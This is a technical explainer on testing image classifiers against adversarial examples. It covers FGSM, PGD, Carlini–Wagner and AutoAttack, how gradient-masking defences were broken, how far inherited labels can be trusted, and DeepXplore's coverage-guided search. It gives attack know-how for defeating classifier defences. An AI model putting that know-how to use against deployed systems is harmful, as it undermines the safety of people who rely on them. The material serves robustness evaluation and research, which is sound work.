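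### Which attack suits a tester

| Attack | What it searches for | Gradient steps per image, in the settings above |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | High loss within ε | 1 |
| Basic iterative method | High loss within ε | 10 at ε = 8/255 |
| PGD | High loss within ε | 7 to 2,000 |
| Carlini–Wagner | Smallest perturbation | 200,000 for each target |

A fixed-limit attack gives robust accuracy at only one ε, but it is fast enough to run on a whole test set. The distances from a smallest-perturbation attack give robust accuracy at every ε. If the distances for five images are 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, where 0 marks an image the classifier already gets wrong, robust accuracy is 40% at an ε of 0.025 and 20% at 0.04.

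The two kinds of attack also produce different images. A smallest-perturbation attack stops just past the boundary, where the top two scores are almost equal, so rounding the pixels to the 256 levels of an image file can undo it. Carlini and Wagner checked for this and, where necessary, adjusted one pixel value at a time until the mistake returned. A fixed-limit attack uses as much perturbation as ε allows, so the classifier's mistakes tend to be more confident and more likely to survive rounding.

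Published comparisons of attacks were unreliable for years because each new attack was tested with its own choice of models and computing budget. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. To compare fixed-limit attacks with attacks that minimize the perturbation, they repeated the fixed-limit attacks at different values of ε to find the smallest that worked. They then scored each attack by how close it came, over the whole range of ε, to the results obtained by taking the smallest perturbation any attack had found for each image. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the smallest perturbation on every image.

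Under the max norm on CIFAR-10, a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size scored highest, at 97.6%. The basic iterative method, by then eight years old, reached 94.6%. FGSM scored 62.9%, the Carlini–Wagner attack 62.5% and DeepFool 46.8%. The Carlini–Wagner score is weak evidence about the quality of the original attack, because the search for *c* had to fit into 2,000 passes. But it does show that the attack is a bad choice for a tester with few passes and a max-norm limit.

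The choice of software mattered almost as much as the choice of attack. One self-adjusting version of PGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in another library, where a default setting restarted it five times and used up the budget. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. A tester who finds no adversarial examples may therefore have a bad implementation. No attack scored 100%, which Cinà and colleagues take as a reason to combine several.

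### When the gradient is no use

An attack can also fail because of the network. Carlini and Wagner's main case was defensive distillation, a 2015 defence that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It trains a network with every score divided by a large constant, say 100, before softmax. A second network of the same design is then trained to reproduce the first one's probabilities, with the same division. The second network classifies images without the division. Since its training compensated for the division, its scores are roughly 100 times as large as normal.

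Multiply the example scores by 100, to 300, 100 and 0. The order of the classes stays the same, but the probability of "dog" is now about 10⁻⁸⁷, too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores it as zero and the probability of "cat" as one. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a sum in which each term contains one of these probabilities or its distance from one:

$$\nabla_x J = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x Z_y + \sum_{i\ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x Z_i$$

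When $p_y = 1$ and every other $p_i = 0$, the loss gradient is exactly zero. FGSM and PGD then do not move the image, even though the decision boundary may be no further away than before.

Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the scores directly, and it succeeded on every image they tried. Distillation still raised the average Euclidean distance on CIFAR-10 from 0.33 to 0.60, but this is far from the near-immunity that the earlier tests suggested. Dividing the scores by 100 again before the attack made L-BFGS work, but FGSM still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

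The general name for this is gradient masking. A network's gradients are masked when they give an attack no useful direction, whether or not there are adversarial examples nearby. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for it in nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They chose defences that were said to withstand white-box attacks but had no mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Attacks designed for each of the seven broke six completely and one partly.

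The masking took three forms. Some defences had "shattered" gradients, which are missing or wrong because part of the computation has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become six ones followed by four zeros, so a small change to the pixel has no effect and the derivative is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding forward through the network, but replaced it with a smooth ramp when they computed the gradient. The resulting gradient is approximate, but good enough over many steps. They called this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation.

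Other defences used randomness. One resized each image to a random size and padded it at random before classification, so a gradient computed for one random draw was wrong for the next. Attackers solved this problem by averaging the gradient over many draws, although the defence's inventors had dismissed a stronger attack of this kind as computationally impossible. A third group passed the image through a long chain of computations, in which gradients shrink to nothing or grow without limit. One of these defences, PixelDefend, used a generative model to move a suspicious image towards a more probable one. The approximation that broke thermometer encoding also broke PixelDefend.

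| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy under the original attacks | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Compression, quilting and other image transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The inventors of thermometer encoding also trained one version on attacked images. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, well below the 47% of Mądry and colleagues' network, which used that kind of training without the encoding. That network was one of the two defences in the study without masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below the claimed figure.

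All nine papers had passed peer review, and most had reported results against multi-step attacks. The failure of a standard attack is therefore poor evidence of robustness when the defence may be masking gradients. Nine papers from one conference cannot establish how common masking was in general.

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make a tester suspicious:

- FGSM succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
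- An attack without access to the gradients succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger ε does not raise the success rate.

The third check is easy to apply. An ε above 0.5 lets an attack turn every image into the same uniform grey, so if a network still classifies most images correctly at that ε, the attack's search has failed and the result is not evidence of robustness. But a network can pass all five checks and still mask its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) noted that researchers had begun treating the list as sufficient proof, and argued that it is not conclusive.

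### Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

After 2018, researchers increasingly expected a new defence to be tested against an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. Athalye and colleagues also recommended running several attacks and counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 and 2 out of ten, and another on images 3 and 4. Each alone gives a robust accuracy of 80%, but together they give 60%.

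Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and the people who test a defence are often its inventors, who have little reason to break it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduces AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to choose.

The first attack is Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size and can stall if that size is badly chosen. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, which can cross the whole permitted region, and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the image with the highest loss so far.

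The second is Auto-PGD with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio ("logits" is another name for the scores before softmax):

$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{Z_y - \max_{i\ne y} Z_i}{Z_{\pi_1} - Z_{\pi_3}}$$

$Z_{\pi_1}$ and $Z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the first class is correct, the loss is −2/3 for scores of 3, 1 and 0, and also for scores of 300, 100 and 0. Multiplying the scores by a constant, as distillation in effect does, therefore leaves the loss unchanged and no longer hinders the attack. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

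The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation, also with nine targets. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so masked gradients cannot stop it. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries. The three gradient attacks take 100 steps per run, or 1,900 steps in total for an image on which all three fail.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that made no random choices. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. One CIFAR-10 model had 93.52% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under Auto-PGD with the new loss. Its accuracy was still 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, so a tester who used only that version would have judged it almost perfectly robust.

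The new loss lowered robust accuracy more than the new step size did. Averaged over 43 models, robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best ordinary PGD with cross-entropy, 54.00% under Auto-PGD with the same loss, 50.47% under ordinary PGD with the new loss, and 48.53% under Auto-PGD with the new loss. AutoAttack made little difference on Mądry and colleagues' networks, which do not mask their gradients. It reduced robust accuracy from 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST.

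AutoAttack remains the standard test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still reports FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, and a Carlini–Wagner loss at ε = 8/255, but describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB on the grounds that it posed no threat to the models under test.

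Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, and later results confirm that it can miss many adversarial examples. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, also lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has obtained by other means. One defence, which keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, had an accuracy of 18.50% under AutoAttack, but more restarts, mostly of Square Attack, reduced this to 7.40%. A more recent defence, MeanSparse, adds an operation to a network that is already robust. Under AutoAttack, this appeared to raise the leading network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack that used the backward approximation of Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 73.10%, eliminating the apparent gain.

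### A failed search and a proof

A successful attack proves that the network is not robust at that image, provided that the original label is still correct for the altered image. When an attack fails, the tester knows only that this search, with these settings, found nothing. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower that limit.

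A proof can show, without a search, that no permitted perturbation changes an image's class. Take a neuron that computes 2$x_1$ − $x_2$ for pixel values of 0.5 and 0.3, and suppose that a positive result means class A. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, the result can change by at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so it lies between 0.4 and 1.0 and the class remains A. In a deep network, verification software calculates such ranges layer by layer. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, so a proof can fail for an image that is robust. The share of images with a proof is therefore a lower limit on robust accuracy.

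The proven lower limit on robust accuracy is sometimes close to the upper limit found by attack. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network, trained so that its robustness could be proven, with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, both at an ε of 8/255. Of the 10,000 test images, the network provably resists every permitted perturbation on 3,224 and fails on 6,736. The other 40 are undecided. For a similarly trained MNIST network at an ε of 0.3, Croce and Hein report a proven robust accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under attack.

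The lower limit came with a large loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, where this network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The networks at the top of the leaderboard do far better on both measures, but their results have no comparable lower limit, so their true robust accuracy could be well below the published figure.

A proof of robustness covers one norm and one ε, so a network that provably resists changes of 8/255 may still fail on an image rotated by a few degrees. It also shows only that the prediction stays the same, not that it is right.

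An attack that misses some adversarial examples is less of a problem for a tester who wants to find faults than for someone who wants to certify a network, because each example it does find is a usable test case. The misses matter more when the tester compares two networks, or two versions of one, by counting the failures found, because the network with fewer may only be harder to search.

### Robust accuracy today

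Among the CIFAR-10 networks for which RobustBench lists no lower figure from another attack, the highest robust accuracy at 8/255 is 73.71%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained this network on attacked versions of 300 million synthetic images and reported the result, rounded to 74%, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. It classifies 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly. An ordinary network with no defence classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but none after the attack.

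This record has stood for two years. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, still ranks the network first. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard a month later, none from after 2024. Researchers may have become less interested in the benchmark, so the lack of newer models does not prove that nobody could do better. Harder tasks leave more room for improvement, such as CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes. The best figure for it on RobustBench is 42.66%.

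These figures apply to classifiers with a fixed list of classes. Multimodal language models usually process images with an encoder, which gives the language model a list of numbers rather than a class. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares several encoders, including the widely used CLIP and variants trained to resist attacks. A CIFAR-10 score cannot replace such a comparison, because an attack on an encoder has a different goal and the language model may respond to the altered numbers in many ways.

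Bartoldson and colleagues also asked how far more computation could raise the CIFAR-10 record. They trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic datasets of varying size and quality, and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90%. They estimate that even with unlimited data of perfect quality, reaching 90% would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. In a small study, people did no better than about 90% on the attacked images, because some no longer showed the class on their label.

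## Where the correct label comes from and when a person must check it

An attack on a classifier produces an image and a prediction, but it doesn't show whether the prediction is right. Adversarial testing judges the prediction by giving the new image the same label as its seed, the original image it was made from. Goodfellow and colleagues described this in 2014, when they compared training on adversarial examples to a kind of learning in which a person labels new images at the model's request. In adversarial training, a heuristic that "copies labels from nearby points" replaces the person.

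Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, spell out what the inherited label replaces. They assume a labelling oracle *O* that gives every possible image its true class, or a "garbage class" if the image shows none of the task's classes. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is then any deliberately constructed image *x*\* for which

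$$f(x^*) \ne O(x^*)$$

In practice, consulting *O* means asking people, so researchers use the seed's label in its place. If the class does change, the inherited label can give the wrong verdict in either direction. For a seed that shows a horse, the possible cases are:

| What people see in the attacked image | Prediction | Verdict by inherited label | True verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | Horse | Correct | Correct |
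| Horse | Dog | Error | Error |
| Dog | Dog | Error | Correct |
| Dog | Horse | Correct | Error |
| Dog | Frog | Error | Error |
| Nothing recognisable | Any class | Correct or error | None |

### Does adversarial testing require manual labelling?

Pei and colleagues write that "adversarial testing requires manual labeling", whereas DeepXplore can label its images by majority vote among several networks. Elsewhere in the paper, they ask for human checks only when the changes to an image are visible. A tester might need a person for three different reasons, and the first, stronger claim is correct for only some of them.

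DeepXplore accepts unlabelled seeds, such as raw frames from a car's camera. A person must label such a frame before the tester can tell which prediction was wrong, but this takes only one label per seed, rather than one per generated image.

In their experiments, however, Pei and colleagues took their image seeds from standard test sets that already had labels. They make the stronger claim while discussing how to retrain a network on generated images, and cite Goodfellow and colleagues for the adversarial version of that method. Goodfellow and colleagues did not need to label the adversarial images by hand, because they gave the FGSM version of each MNIST digit the same label as the original. Training a network on both versions reduced its error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. The claim is therefore too strong when the seeds are labelled and the changes are too small to affect the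 class.

There is more reason to involve a person when the change is visible. DeepXplore can brighten or darken a whole image, cover part of it with a rectangle, or scatter small black patches over it to imitate dirt on a lens. A badly placed rectangle could hide the object that the label names. The verification engineer Yoav Hollander objected that comparing networks cannot expose a mistake they all make. Pei and colleagues replied, in comments he published in Foretellix's *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems*, that a tester could examine a single network by extending adversarial testing to realistic changes such as lighting, but that "the major problem with this approach is lack of data labels". An arbitrary perturbation can change the true class, and without a person to judge the image it is hard to tell whether the network is right.

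That argument is sound for visible changes. It also applies to DeepXplore's own images, because DeepXplore labels them by a vote among networks, which doesn't confirm that a person would agree with the label.

The last reason for a person to check the label is that a perturbation within a standard ε may change the true class of a labelled seed image. Pei and colleagues do not consider this case.

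### Noticing a change and losing the class

People can often see perturbations at the usual limits. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), participants identified attacked images most of the time once ε reached 4/255, and more than 80% of the time at 8/255, the standard limit for CIFAR-10.

But people can still recognize the class of some visibly damaged images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested an attack that lays geometric masks over photographs from a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Six people classified 25 images at each difficulty level and stayed above 93% accuracy at every level, while networks without adversarial fine-tuning often did much worse even at the easy level. The human answers showed that the inherited labels were nearly always right for this attack, which the researchers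 could not have known without asking people.

Some attacks have no norm limit and instead change an image's colours or content. Because no norm guarantees that these changes are hard to see, *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a procedure for testing whether people notice them. A tester who reuses the original image's label also needs to ask people which class they see.

When the attacked network has had only ordinary training, small perturbations seldom change what people see, but they can have measurable effects. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found that images which fool many networks at once also influence people who have very little time to look. Bartoldson and colleagues, summarising that experiment, note that people with enough time generally classified the images correctly. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues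 (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also report an influence on people's choices. Such an influence can be statistically real even if people would still give nearly every image its original label.

The way researchers ask people to label an adversarial image has a large effect on the answers. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could reliably predict the labels a machine would give to a wide range of adversarial images, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guessing from features such as colour, helped by a short list of possible answers. When its experiments controlled for such factors, agreement fell almost to chance. Guessing that a machine would call a patch of orange static a starfish is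 also different from judging that the picture shows a starfish. When checking labels, it is therefore safer to ask people what the image shows and to offer them every class in the task as well as "none of these".

### Why attacks on robust networks change the class more often

Training on attacked images makes a network less sensitive to faint patterns that people do not notice. After this training, an attack that succeeds is more likely to have changed something that people also use to recognise the object.

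In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether adversarial perturbations change the category people see in an image. They attacked an ordinary ResNet50 and three robustly trained versions, starting from the same photographs of animals. People saw each altered image for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories. Perturbations from the ordinary network had little effect on people's answers, even at a Euclidean size of 30. With perturbations of the same size from one of the robust networks, about 90% of answers differed from the original photograph's category. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, while chance would give 11%. Showing the images for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

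A Euclidean size of 30 is larger than most tests allow. Each image in this experiment has 150,528 values, so changing every value by 8/255 gives a Euclidean size of about 12. The experiment shows how much the choice of attacked network matters, but not how many labels fail at a standard ε.

Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether attacked CIFAR-10 images still matched their original labels. Their record-setting robust network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images when they ran AutoAttack at an ε of 8/255. Three members of the research team classified those 2,629 attacked images, marked each answer as low or high confidence, and then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4 served as a fourth rater. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave its original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. Under this rule, 727 images were invalid, or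 28% of the network's errors.

For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same answer as the network, but the benchmark counted the network's answer as an error. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive because the attack had added visible features of another class, such as a bird or a deer. The other invalid images were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

Their estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels comes from a different calculation. The three people correctly classified an average of about 64% of the 2,629 images. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, an error of 9.5%. Some of that is ordinary human error on 32 × 32 pixel images, because the raters also misclassified some of the unaltered versions. The 727 invalid images make up 7.3% of the test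 set, but the validity rule is lenient. An image that one person confidently calls a horse stays valid even if everyone else sees a dog.

Neither figure is precise, because there were only three human raters, all from the team that built the network. Both figures also describe an unusually robust network. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network fails on almost every image under the same attack, mostly because of changes that mean nothing to people, so the share of lost labels should be much smaller. The networks in the DeepXplore experiments had ordinary training, so the 10% estimate is a poor guide to how often inherited labels would have failed there. It is a better guide to modern tests of robust networks.

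Removing the 727 invalid images raises the robust network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. This correction is incomplete because nobody inspected the 7,371 attacked images counted as correctly classified. If the attack also changed the true class of some of these images, the network misclassified them.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) gives two more examples of lost labels. The attacked model combined predictions from many layers of one network. At an ε of 8/255, the attack changed the model's answer from "house" to "road" on one image and from "sea" to "mountain" on another. A lecture audience, picking from a short list of classes, mostly chose the new answers too. With only two images and a short list of choices, this is weak evidence of how common lost labels are, but it shows that they can occur at the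 standard limit.

Fort mainly examined a programming error in someone else's attack on the same kind of model. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured ε from the previous round's result instead of from the seed, so the total perturbation could reach 160/255. The published robust accuracy was close to zero, but it was calculated by giving each image its seed's label, even though the attack had heavily overwritten the images with noise. A tester can catch this kind of mistake without human raters by comparing each finished image with its seed.

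### When the class changes but the prediction does not

Adversarial testing looks for images whose class stays the same while the prediction changes. Tramèr and colleagues studied the reverse, where a small perturbation changes the class that people see but not the prediction. They call these images invariance-based adversarial examples. In one of their MNIST images, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. An overly robust classifier still labels it a 3, and adversarial testing would record that label as correct.

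To generate such images automatically, the researchers took a test digit and searched the dataset for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations. They then altered the test digit to resemble that one, keeping the change within ε. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted an image's class as changed if at least 70% of people agreed on a new one.

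| Images | Share whose class changed |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| ε = 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ε = 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The usual limit for MNIST is an ε of 0.3. Changes within this limit can still alter the digit a person reads, because people see shades of grey and a faint stroke in the right place can change what they read. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument for 0.25, which treats each pixel as either ink or blank, seems to cover 0.3 too, since ink stays at 0.7 or above and blank paper at 0.3 or below. Rounding each pixel would therefore restore the original digit, but people don't round pixels when they read.

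Robust training made the networks worse at these images. An undefended network gave the same label as people for 33% of the digits whose class had changed at ε = 0.3, while a network trained with PGD at that ε did so for none. The PGD-trained network had learned to give the same label after any change of that size, even one that turned the image into a different digit.

Even a network with a mathematical proof of robustness often disagreed with people about these images. Another research group had proved that its network would classify at least 87% of MNIST test digits correctly under any perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples at that ε, the network's predictions matched the inherited label 96% of the time, but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it guarantees a match with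 the inherited label, which is wrong for many of these images.

The experiment shows that a max-norm limit of 0.3 does not guarantee that the original label stays correct. Its percentages do not measure how often an ordinary attack changes a digit's class, because Tramèr and colleagues searched for class changes, while FGSM and PGD search for a higher loss.

With a smaller ε, the original label would remain correct for more of the changed images, but the test would also exclude many harmless changes that a classifier should withstand. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with two perturbations of an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch, each with a Euclidean size of 19. One is random noise that people cannot see, and the other replaces the bird with a pineapple.

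They also prove that finding a better distance measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Suppose some measure always placed an image closer to every image of its own class than to any image of another class. A program could then classify every image correctly by storing one labelled example per class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example.

### Images with no class, or more than one

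In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from random images instead of photographs, so the images they generated had no label to inherit. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly made random changes and kept those that raised the network's confidence in some class. On MNIST, the median confidence was 99.99% after 200 rounds, for digits that no person could recognise. On ImageNet, changing pixels independently gave a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although for 45 classes it produced static-like images that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. Another version, which generated regular patterns, reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds.

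Such an image belongs in the garbage class, so no label on the classifier's fixed list can be right. Counting the prediction as a misclassification makes little sense, because the classifier had no way to decline to answer. The fault is the high confidence, which a tester can judge without knowing a true class once a person has confirmed that the image shows nothing recognisable. Coverage-guided generation can have the same problem. Pei and colleagues told Hollander that DeepXplore also finds disagreements between networks when it starts from random inputs, but that the results do not look like real images.

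Everyone can recognise something in other generated images, but people disagree about what it is. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, used an image generator to produce digits near the boundaries between a network's classes, or digits that two networks classify differently. They collected 116,715 judgments from 246 people on 19,943 images, about six per image. People were clearly divided on more than half of the images. If only one person had labelled each of these, the tester would have had a definite label and no sign that someone else might disagree.

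Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) explain in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* how copying the seed's label to an adversarial image can introduce errors. Suppose everyone reads the seed as a horse, but after the attack the correct description is 90% horse and 10% something else. If many such images keep the label "horse", at least about 10% of the labels will be wrong, even though "horse" is still the best single answer for each. Under certain assumptions, they prove that label error has a minimum level, which rises with ε while ε is small and is higher when the original images were already ambiguous.

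Their experiments support this indirectly. Networks trained on a fixed set of attacked CIFAR-10 images with inherited labels overfitted, as networks do when labels are wrong. The overfitting was prominent at larger ε, such as 16/255. Random noise caused no overfitting even at 80/255. No people judged the images, so the experiments do not show how many labels were wrong.

A robust network can substitute for human raters only if it agrees with them. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested how closely such networks agree with people. They generated 1,008 images that pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers assigned to different classes, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes, with ten people judging each image. The four classifiers used to make the images agreed with people about half the time on the images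 designed to make them disagree. This result follows partly from the test's design, because when two classifiers choose different classes and the person must pick one of the two, exactly one classifier matches the person.

The result for 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the images, is more informative. These networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Chance is 50%, so the networks reproduced only part of what people's judgments had in common. Reznik and colleagues deliberately chose difficult images, so agreement on typical attacked photographs is probably higher, but difficult images are the ones whose labels a tester most needs to check.

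### How much lost labels can change the result

Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 labelled seed images, and the network misclassifies 260 of the attacked images, judged by the labels inherited from the seeds. The network's measured robust accuracy is 74%. Suppose also that 100 of the attacked images no longer fit their inherited labels, but the tester does not know which. These proportions are close to Bartoldson and colleagues' estimates.

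The number of true errors depends on where the 100 images are. If all of them are among the 260 recorded errors, and the network's answer always matches what people now see, only 160 errors are real. If all of them are among the 740 recorded successes, and each shows a new class, the network was wrong about every one and made 360 errors. In general,

$$\text{true errors} = 260 - a + b, \qquad a + b \le 100$$

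where *a* is the number of recorded errors on which the network was actually right, and *b* is the number of recorded successes on which it was actually wrong. True robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 64% to 84%. Images with no recognisable class should be left out of both the errors and the total. If all 100 were of that kind and all were among the recorded errors, the result would be 160 errors in 900 images, or 17.8%.

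Checking a random sample narrows the range. Suppose people check 100 of the 260 recorded errors, chosen at random, and agree with the network on 30. The best estimate of *a* is then 30% of 260, or 78, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60 to 96. Because only 100 images lost their label, *b* can be at most 40 if *a* is 60. The number of true errors is now between 164 and 240, instead of between 160 and 360.

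A real tester would not know the total of 100 in advance, and would need a second sample, drawn from the recorded successes. Suppose that people see a new class in 2 of 100 such images. That rate suggests about 15 hidden errors among all 740 recorded successes, with a 95% interval from 2 to about 52. The two samples together give a best estimate of 260 − 78 + 15 = 197 true errors. If both intervals hold, the number is between 166 and 252. Leaving out the second sample would bias the result, because checking only the recorded errors can only lower the error count.

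If five people judge each image, the two samples take 1,000 judgments, compared with 5,000 for the whole set. The reduction is greater for larger tests, because the precision of a percentage depends mainly on how many images people inspect. Two samples of 100 would give nearly the same precision for 10,000 attacked images as for 1,000.

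## How coverage-guided generation works in DeepXplore

DeepXplore changes a seed image step by step until several networks built for the same task no longer agree on its class. It also steers each step towards activating a neuron that no earlier test image has activated. Pei and colleagues argue that a search needs both goals, because searching only for coverage may find few errors, and searching only for disagreement may keep exposing the same underlying fault.

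### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates, or drives above a threshold *t*. For a set of inputs *T* and a network's neurons *N*, the formula is:

$$\text{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists x \in T,\ \text{out}(n, x) > t\}|}{|N|}$$

The formula printed in the DeepXplore paper has "for all" (∀) where this one has "there exists" (∃). Taken literally, it would count only the neurons that every input activates, so adding a test image could lower coverage but never raise it. The ∀ is almost certainly a mistake, because Pei and colleagues describe their experiments as counting a neuron as covered if its output passes the threshold "for at least one input". They repeat those words in a shorter 2019 version of the paper, and *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) also restates the definition as requiring only that some input activate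 the neuron.

Where layers differed in their range of outputs, Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer separately for each input:

$$\text{scaled} = \frac{\text{out} - \min}{\max - \min}$$

Here min and max are the lowest and highest outputs in that layer for that input. The table shows a layer of four neurons and three inputs, with the scaled values in brackets:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
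|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 (1.00) | 1 (0.25) | 0 (0) | 2 (0.50) |
| B | 10 (1.00) | 6 (0.60) | 0 (0) | 2 (0.20) |
| C | 0 (0) | 1 (0.20) | 0 (0) | 5 (1.00) |
| Covered at *t* = 0.25? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Covered at *t* = 0.75? | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Coverage is 75% at the lower threshold and 50% at the higher one. Pei and colleagues used both thresholds, in different experiments. If the formula used "for all", coverage would be zero at both thresholds, because no neuron is above 0.25 on all three inputs.

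After scaling, neuron 1's output of 4 on input A becomes 1, the maximum, while neuron 2's larger output of 6 on input B becomes less than 0.75. The highest output in a layer always becomes 1, so every image activates at least one neuron per layer at any threshold below 1, unless all the layer's outputs are equal.

Most image classifiers also have convolutional layers, in which a neuron applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image and so produces a grid of outputs instead of one number. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up that shares two authors with DeepXplore, averages the grid and compares the average with the threshold. This can hide a strong response in one place. For example, a 3 × 3 grid with 0.9 in one cell and zeros elsewhere averages 0.1, which is below DeepTest's threshold of 0.2.

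The argument for neuron coverage assumes that each neuron tends to detect its own feature. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that tells faces from cars and has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. If it mistakes a clown's face for a car, ordinary test photographs will probably never reveal the error, because few contain a red nose. They also compared the neurons that pairs of MNIST digits activated in LeNet-5, a network with 268 neurons. Each digit activated about 84 neurons. Two digits of the same class shared an average of 74.2 active neurons, and two digits of different classes shared 45.9. Activation patterns therefore differ by class, as one would expect in any working classifier. The comparison does not show that faults are more common among the neurons that a test set did not activate.

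### The search

The inputs to the algorithm are a set of unlabelled seeds, two or more trained networks and a target for neuron coverage. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Take the next seed and note the class *c* that all the networks assign to it.
2. Pick one network at random. The search will try to change this network's answer.
3. Pick at random a neuron that no generated test image has activated so far.
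4. Add up a disagreement term and a weighted coverage term, and compute the derivative of the sum with respect to every pixel.
5. Alter this gradient so that the step makes only the permitted kind of change.
6. Multiply the altered gradient by the step size *s* and add the result to the image.
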